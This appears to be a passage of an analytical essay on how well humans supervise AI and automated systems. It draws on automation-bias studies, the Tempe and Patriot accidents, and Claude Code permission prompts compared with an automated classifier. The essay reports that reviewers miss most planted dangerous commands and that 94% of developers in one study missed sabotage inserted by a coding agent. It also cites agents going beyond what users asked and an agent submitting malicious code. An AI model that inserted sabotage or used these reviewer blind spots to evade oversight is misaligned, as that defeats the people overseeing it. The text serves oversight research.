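If all three premises hold, the pair can let through more errors than either partner would alone. Suppose an AI tool gets 5% of a hospital's prescriptions wrong. If the hospital ran the tool unsupervised, it would add a program that blocks unusual doses and stops four errors in five, so 1% of prescriptions would reach patients with a mistake. A pharmacist working alone gets 2% wrong. The hospital instead has the pharmacist approve the tool's prescriptions and, because someone is now checking them, never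 installs the program. If the pharmacist overlooks 60% of the tool's errors, 3% of prescriptions reach patients with a mistake.

These invented numbers show only that such a failure is possible. A pharmacist who overlooked 10% of the errors would let through 0.5%, which is better than both alternatives.

### When both partners miss the same errors

The calculation in this example follows a general formula:

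undetected error rate = AI's error rate × chance that the human misses an error, given that the AI has made one.

For the careful pharmacist this is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and for the careless one it is 5% × 60%, or 3%. The second factor is easy to get wrong. A hospital that finds its pharmacists overlook 10% of ordinary prescribing errors can use that figure only if they are just as likely to notice the AI's errors.

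One reason a human and an AI may not fail independently is that some cases are hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment on 27 independently developed versions of a computer program. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, tumours that radiologists find hard to diagnose on a mammogram tend to be hard for AI too.

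Training can also leave an AI with errors that people tend to miss. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, so the remaining errors will resemble those that people don't spot. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 answers and its reviewer catches 45. Training then removes 40 of the errors that the reviewer would have caught. The AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the reviewer, though no worse at the task, now misses five errors in ten instead of five in 50. The undetected error rate is still 0.5%, so the AI's improvement has not made the pair any safer.

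A third reason is that people defer to the AI. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often human and AI errors overlapped on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They combined the answers of three human raters by vote. Without help, these committees answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

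Other raters saw Sonnet's three leading answers, in random order and with a short rationale for each, before they chose. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%, because the suggestions helped them on questions that Sonnet got right but misled them on questions it got wrong. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which raised the share of all questions that both the human and Sonnet got wrong to about 28%.

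With help from Google's Gemini, which broke questions into parts and filled in most of the answers, human accuracy rose to 64.5%. But where Gemini was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy would have concluded that Gemini's help improved oversight.

Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, and their raters were online workers, not experts. A randomized trial that Amoei and colleagues cite provides stronger evidence of deference. Physicians' accuracy fell by 14 to 18 percentage points when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations, despite their 20 hours of training in using AI.

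Measuring how much a clinician's and an AI's errors overlap before relying on the pair is hard because joint errors are rare. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record the errors of clinicians and an AI on the same cases, and reject the AI if both err together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts. In their hypothetical example, clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the AI on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%. At that rate, a pair with independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, and in only 60% of audits of 20,000 cases.

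### Experiments with an unaided control group

Researchers need a group without an aid to test whether people look at less evidence when they have one. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick included such a group in an experiment published in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a moving target centred, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone.

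Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that their gauges and map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to routine events | 83.0 of 88 (94%) | 71.9 of 88 (82%) |
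| Unannounced events missed (omission errors) | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| False instructions followed (commission errors) | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses overall | 88.7 of 100 | 83.7 of 100 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, whereas those without it noticed nearly all of them. This strongly supports the claim that people monitor less when a machine is monitoring too.

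But the aid also improved overall performance. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses to routine events and made about six more errors on the events where it failed. They would have been better off without the aid if each of those errors did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on a routine event. Someone who obeyed the aid blindly would have been right on 88 events, so the students' supervision added less than one correct response in 100.

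The students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which a co-pilot also watched for events while doing arithmetic. Adding the co-pilot made no significant difference to either kind of error. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) relates such results to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group, and suggests that people may treat a computer as another member of the group.

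A flight simulator experiment casts doubt on the first premise, that people who work alone look at the evidence. *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task* (Kennedy, 2021) analysed whether 60 people noticed a truck on the runway as they landed. Some flew manually, some with partial automation, and some with full automation. Those with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck, and the other two groups did not differ significantly. Participants rated manual flying as the most demanding, so it may have left them too little attention for the runway. Working without automation makes people look at whatever the task requires, but they can still miss things it does not require them to look for.

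### The ironies of automation

People can also get worse at catching errors the longer they work with automation. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which leaves the operator with the hardest parts and less practice at the job. An operator who takes over when the automation fails may need more skill than someone who does the work by hand every day, because the situation is probably unusual. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training when their systems are automated.

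Another irony is that designers often automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. If the person could reliably judge every decision in the time available, there would be less reason to automate the task. This problem arises when a supervisor has to repeat most of the work to find out whether it is right. Some work is easier to check. Checking a sudoku solution is much easier than finding one, and a programmer can run a test without knowing how to write the code that passes it.

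Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the out-of-the-loop problem. People who watch an automated system instead of controlling it are slower to recognise a failure and worse at taking over. Their skills may have faded through lack of practice, or they may not know what the system was doing just before it failed. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris separated these causes in a 1995 experiment that was too short for skills to fade. People who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions by hand after it failed. They perceived the basic facts of the situation as well as others did, but understood them less well.

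The human's miss rate in the joint-error formula can therefore rise over time even if the AI does not change. If a hospital measures its pharmacists' miss rate in their first month with an AI tool, that figure may be too low two years later, when some of them have rarely worked out a dose themselves.

### A supervisor in place of other safeguards

There is much less evidence for the premise about organisations than for the one about individuals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their results. This suggests that people are often the main safeguard, but it does not show what other safeguards developers would have added if nobody had been available.

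Claude Code is one example that fits the premise. When Anthropic stopped asking many users to approve each action, it replaced the prompts with an automated check. But many experienced users had already let the agent run with full automatic approval, without having to add any other protection. Organisations can also remove a supervisor simply to save money. The second premise is therefore best read as describing a responsible organisation rather than a typical one.

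More commonly, a supervisor displaces other safeguards by giving a false impression of control. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations often treat a reviewer's formal presence as proof that someone is in control, even when the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to intervene. It calls this "fictional human oversight". An organisation that knew it had no effective reviewer would know that it needed another safeguard.

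### Comparing pairs with the better partner

Experiments that measure the human alone, the AI alone and the two together can show whether pairing often makes performance worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

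On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both partners when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain both results, but they did not test this directly.

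This meta-analysis is weaker evidence for the argument than it may appear. A combination can do worse than the better partner but still do better than the other, as happened with hotel reviews. The argument is about errors that neither partner would have made alone, and an average can hide these. The experiments also did not give the unsupervised AI the extra safeguards that the second premise assumes. Most of them measured ordinary accuracy, but safety often depends on rare errors that do great harm.

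The results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations did worse than the better partner in tasks that required choosing between set options (g = −0.27), but not in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Later studies with newer models have found a similar gap between what human-AI pairs could achieve and what they do. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people and GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly. Humans were right and the model wrong on another 8.9%, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78%. Software that chose between the human and model answers based on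 stated confidence scored only 69.3%.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of this gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant. The suggestions did little to help people catch errors, which is a supervisor's main job.

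Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, offer a framework for improving the performance of human–AI pairs. They divide the work into reasoning, memory and attention, and ask which partner is better at each. For example, an AI might scan all the data for anomalies while a person decides what the unusual ones mean. They conclude that pairs gain most in complex, uncertain tasks where the partners make different errors.

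That conclusion is plausible, but Gonzalez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that compared how accurate the partners were, not whether they made mistakes on the same cases. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from laboratories, small deployments and prototypes.

### Where pairs do better

Medicine offers some of the best examples of successful human–AI combinations. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both physicians and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because physicians and models made different errors. But the researchers combined answers that the physicians and models had produced separately, so the physicians were not supervising an AI and had no chance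 to defer to one.

Supervisors also do well when an error is visible in the output. *For the record*, a review of research on automated medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who used the draft removed these false details, while the least experienced one left them in.

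Having the AI check the human instead might also preserve the differences between them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI that acts only as an adviser or auditor makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. On this view, even a mediocre AI would be useful if it caught what people tend to miss.

But an AI can defer to a person too. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which a clinician and a model each listed possible diagnoses. The model's list included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model answered first, and in 48% when it answered second. An auditor, human or AI, adds little protection if it repeats the work it is supposed to check.

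### What an AI leaves out of its report

Errors of omission are harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether AI models leave out dangers they would report if asked a broader question. Each of 64 short texts described a medical image with a lump in the lung and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When asked for all significant findings, the four models tested reported the second finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

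More capable models did not always do better. On a smaller set of cases, GPT-5 never mentioned the second finding when given the narrow request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 usually mentioned it, even when Shin told it to report only the lump. The large differences between developers suggest that training can reduce the problem. None of these models is among the newest.

One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the same is true of people. When researchers asked radiologists to search chest scans for lumps, 83% failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had added. It makes little difference to a supervisor whether the AI overlooked the danger or considered it outside the request, because the report omits it either way.

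Shin did not test whether a human who reads only the report can recover the missing finding, but the answer follows partly from logic. If the AI would write the same report about the lump whether or not the lung had collapsed, the report contains no information about the collapse. Even an ideal reader could only guess, based on how common collapsed lungs are. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes the same point about legal documents. A lawyer can look up a citation to see whether an AI invented it, but can find a missing precedent only by repeating the research.

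Readers can still notice some omissions, because they know what a good report should contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the factual errors. A radiologist might likewise notice that a report never mentions the rest of the lung. They would then know to look at the scan, but not what they would find there.

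Missed findings are much easier to recover when the checker has the original evidence. Shin gave a second model both the narrow report and the full description of the image, and asked it to flag anything critical that the report had left out. It recovered the missing finding in all 24 cases, and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that had no second finding. The task was fairly easy, since the description stated the danger in words. But a human with access to the scan would have a similar opportunity if they looked at it with a broader question in mind. If they also looked only for lumps, they would be prone to miss the same findings as the AI.

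### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

According to the report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. The operator, who had been looking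 down at a phone, looked up about a second before the crash.

The board concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had enough time to react, so a human driving alone and watching the road would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. People also use phones while driving ordinary cars, but a driver who has to steer cannot look away for long without drifting out of the lane.

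Uber's software would have hit Herzberg with or without an operator. But the car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking system. In simulations of the crash, Volvo found this system would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had turned this braking system off during automated driving to keep it from interfering with the test system, and relied on the operator instead.

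The crash fits this argument closely, because Herzberg would probably have survived if the car had been driven by an attentive human without Uber's software, or had been automated with Volvo's braking on. Uber's test car had neither the driver's full attention nor the automatic brakes. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months earlier. After the crash, it changed its system so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which shows that it never had to choose between a human supervisor and automatic brakes.

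### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed its two crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for an enemy missile, killing the pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the first case found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not return a valid identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They also had poor communications with other units because some of their equipment was still in transit.

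Here it is less clear that either partner would have done better alone. A Patriot in automatic mode would have fired based on the same classification. A person with only a radar screen would have seen an unidentified object descending quickly towards them and might also have fired. The inquiry judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the pair could have caught the mistake by waiting. But the crew's training emphasised quick reactions and trust in the system.

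The shootdowns are therefore a better example of a supervisor who adds little protection than of a pair that does worse than either partner would alone. The crew had the authority to refuse, but almost all of their information came from the system they were supposed to check. In the formula, their chance of missing an error the system had made was very high.

In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but not a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false targets, nearly as many as the real ones. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training so that they could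 use it.

### Why blame lands on the supervisor

In 2019, prosecutors in the Tempe case found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The safety board also named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors.

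The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even those the person had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

People blame the supervisor partly because the supervisor had the last chance to prevent the accident. The supervisor's mistake is also easy to identify. A camera recorded the Tempe operator looking down, while the decisions to delay braking, turn off Volvo's system and use a single operator involved many people over many months. The supervisor's job description also makes them responsible for catching errors, whether or not anyone could do so reliably.

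It is reasonable to hold supervisors responsible for some failures. The Tempe operator broke Uber's rules by using a phone, and a supervisor who faces no consequences has less reason to pay attention. Gonzalez and colleagues also argue that humans should remain accountable for important decisions because an AI cannot bear responsibility. But that principle does not determine which human should be accountable, and it could also apply to the engineers who set the braking delay and the managers who approved the staffing.

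Responsibility also depends on who could have foreseen the failure. Suppose each operator in a fleet of 40 test cars is inattentive 5% of the time. On average, two cars are driving with nobody watching the road. No one can predict which operator will be inattentive when a pedestrian appears, but the company can predict that someone will be. It can also do more to reduce the danger than any individual operator can, for example by adding automatic braking. Cameras inside Uber's cars could have shown how often operators looked away, but its managers seldom reviewed the recordings.

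Investigators sometimes look beyond the supervisor for causes. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss listed several contributing factors that would have remained with a different crew, including the Patriot's classification rules, the crew's training, the battery's poor communications and the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment.

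## People approving the actions of AI agents

A developer can supervise a coding agent through its permission requests, its proposed plan, its reasoning trace (a running account in ordinary language of what it is doing and why) and the finished code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never set out to read its reasoning. They focused on agreeing on a plan beforehand and reviewing the code afterwards, and they took shortcuts in the review. Some checked the plan instead of the code, assuming the agent had followed it. Some accepted code because it passed its tests, or skimmed a summary for anything odd. When the work involved a programming language or library they didn't know, some simply trusted the agent.

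These shortcuts save a lot of time, but a plan doesn't show steps the agent adds later, and tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. The developers in these interviews also gave their agents mostly small tasks, which may be why they saw little need to watch the agents work.

A supervisor cannot realistically read everything an agent writes. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about five. A single agent can therefore write six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read.

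Permission requests can be easy to avoid or hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports involved both problems.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

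According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Users who trusted the agent blindly, or were too tired to object to anything, would not reject so many plans.

Several differences between the two kinds of request could explain the gap. A plan is in ordinary language, arrives at a natural pause and concerns what the developer wants, so the developer usually has an opinion about it. A permission request is often a line of code that interrupts something else, and it is usually harmless. The gap doesn't prove that people catch bad plans more reliably than bad commands. Plans probably need changing much more often, and nobody has counted the bad plans that users approved.

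Many users have also arranged to see fewer approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that Anthropic describes the growing use of automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust.

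Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers one permission request after another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives it as a reason for replacing these requests with an automated check. Scrutiny may decline because people get tired, as the name suggests, or because they have learned to expect safe requests.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

An approval rate does not show how many dangerous commands get through, so Anthropic measured this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, published in August 2026. The testers, recruited by a research company, knew they were taking part in an evaluation but were not told which behaviour it measured. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether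 the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because the experimenters had changed only the text.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic then tested its automated classifier, the AI model that decides which actions to block in Claude Code's auto mode, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

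Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

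If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, people would have blocked 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 16. They blocked six. If each tester's decision counts as a separate trial, the probability of so few blocks by chance is less than 1%. The most likely reason is that some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous, so multiplying the two miss rates would underestimate how often people and the classifier both miss a dangerous command.

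### What a human reviewer added

Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier's would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Shared errors are only a minor reason the gain is so small. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have blocked about 16 additional commands instead of six. If they had blocked 80% of the commands the classifier missed, they would have blocked an additional 93.

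The testers' skill at telling dangerous commands from safe ones is harder to judge, because Anthropic does not report how many safe commands they rejected. Claude Code's users reject 3% of all prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at that rate, their sensitivity (d′) would have been about 0.8, compared with about 2.5 for the supervisor in the earlier example, who caught 80% of harmful requests and rejected 5% of sound ones.

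The testers gave their answers without seeing the classifier's, so their six catches to every 116 misses may not show how much a human reviewer can add. A reviewer would have more time for each command if shown only the few that the classifier is unsure about, but might look even less carefully at a command after learning that the classifier had already approved it.

People may also have more to contribute when the project is their own. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not expect it to overwrite the history of those changes. The user knows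 what they meant, and the classifier lacks that information. A paid tester in an artificial project has much less of it than a real user. Anthropic said that switching to the classifier might be a step backwards for someone who was carefully approving every action.

### Limits of the experiment

The low stakes probably made the testers less careful. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a command than a tester who will never see the project again. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful, but they had no reason to think the evaluation was about permission prompts.

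Each tester also faced only one dangerous command, so the result estimates how people respond to the first danger in a session, which is when pilots in simulators missed the most. It cannot show whether testers would have improved after catching one, or whether the 143 who blocked the command were consistently careful or just happened to be paying attention at that moment.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code submissions. It built the classifier to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the planted commands were typical examples of these, the test favoured the classifier. But only a very large bias could account for the difference between 89% and 13.6%. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that the classifier was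 better than constant human approval, but pointed out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He was more sceptical of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

People also missed a lot in an experiment cited by Long and colleagues, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitoring program gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Reviewers do sometimes stop a dangerous change. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a case in which the maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code from an AI agent.

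### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Between May and June 2026, it collected sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least equivalent to deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

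These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common harm was among all sessions. Suppose that each mode had 100,000 sessions, and that the safety systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. Manual approval would then have 63 seriously harmful sessions and auto mode would have 72, even though auto mode's share of flagged sessions is lower. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for instance, they also flagged dangerous attempts that the classifier had blocked.

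Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who followed that advice would have used manual approval where mistakes do the most damage. The nearly threefold difference is large and in the same direction as the experiment's result, but it is weak evidence that auto mode caused less harm.

### Why people approve dangerous commands

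Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline from 17% to 5%. Testers may also have learned to trust the prompts, because every earlier one had been harmless. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since each safe prompt both adds to the tester's effort and gives them another reason to expect the next one to be safe. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the commands were no harder to recognise later in a session.

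The decline may also be partly due to which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic did not assign testers at random to short and long sessions, and those who click through prompts without reading get through more of them. Suppose that careful testers block 40% of dangerous commands throughout a session and careless ones block 3%. The overall rate would be 17% if 38% of testers were careful, and 5% if only 5% were. Selection could therefore explain the whole decline only if nearly all the careful testers had dropped out of the later group, so it more plausibly explains part of it.

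The decline accounts for few of the misses. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17%, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 misses (4%). Early in the session, before they had answered many prompts, they were already missing about 83% of the commands they should have blocked.

Lack of skill could explain a rate that was low from the start. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. People found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and the rate rose with skill, from 17% among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones. But finding these defects required careful reasoning, whereas Anthropic describes its commands as clearly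 dangerous. Anthropic could have tested how much skill mattered by showing people the same commands with nothing else to do and asking which were dangerous, but it reports no such test.

Dissanayake and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for learned trust. People caught 50% of silent defects (12 of 24) in the task immediately after one in which the agent had visibly failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 9% (1 of 11). One success is unlikely to exhaust people, but it could restore their confidence in the agent. The 9% figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Detection also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after people had seen how their earlier solutions had performed, whereas simple fatigue would have lowered it.

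People were mostly unaware of the defects they missed. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of this difference may be the time it takes to find and repair a defect.

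If people miss dangerous actions because they are rare, they should do better when bad actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, taking an average of eight seconds per decision. This is far above 13.6%, but the descriptions were in plain language and there were only 18 prompts, so the difference may not be due to how common the bad actions were. Some of the seven actions also posed little danger. In this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

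Results from another of Yan's groups cast some doubt on the idea that people approve unrequested actions because such actions are rare. For these 44 people, a model approved eight of the harmless actions, which left ten prompts, seven of them for unrequested actions. Unrequested actions therefore made up 70% of the prompts people saw instead of 39%, but people blocked only 53.9% of them, no more than the first group did. Rarity may still matter at lower rates, since even 39% is much higher than most developers would encounter.

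The explanation that best fits this evidence is that people expect requests to be safe, and that many of the testers already did before the session began. People learn this expectation from ordinary use of coding agents, where almost every request is harmless. Fatigue may add to it over a long session, but a rested person with the same expectation would still approve most dangerous commands. If this is right, breaks alone would help less than the term "approval fatigue" suggests.

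### Supervising several agents at once

Many developers now run several agents in parallel, often to avoid sitting idle while one works. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of coding agents at a research organisation within Microsoft. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time, and the most they had run at once ranged from three to eight. They most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response. They would turn to a session and find it had been waiting for an answer. One forgot what they had told the first agent by the time they returned to it. Another, absorbed in one session, sometimes missed alerts from the others, which looks like attentional tunnelling.

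Each additional agent takes a fixed amount of attention if the supervisor reviews its requests properly. Suppose each agent makes 20 requests an hour and each request takes a minute to understand. Reviewing the requests of three agents would then fill the hour. At eight seconds per request, the pace of Yan's participants, the same 60 requests would take eight minutes. A developer who wants to run three agents and do other work has a strong incentive to decide at the faster pace.

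*ParallelPilot* is also the name of a tool that Long and colleagues built to make this easier. It helps developers divide up the work and has a dashboard that highlights agents that need attention. In an experiment, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with the tool, and another 20 minutes for six similar tasks without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the peak number of agents each developer ran at once averaged 3.3, compared with 2.3 without it. They also reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The developers did not have to review the code, so the experiment did not test whether the tool would help them catch more errors.

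*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster and at greater scale than people can follow. It warns that oversight can reach this point long before any visible failure. The organisation would still see a supervisor answering every request, even as the supervisor gave each one less and less thought.

Workers in other jobs also report strain. Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Those whose AI work required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026),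 the workers most at risk used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents.

The survey cannot show that oversight caused the strain, because people with demanding jobs may both use more AI tools and feel more tired. Workers' ratings of their own productivity are also often unreliable. The survey measured how people felt, not which errors they missed, so it is better evidence that overseeing AI is tiring than that tired people oversee it badly.

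### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

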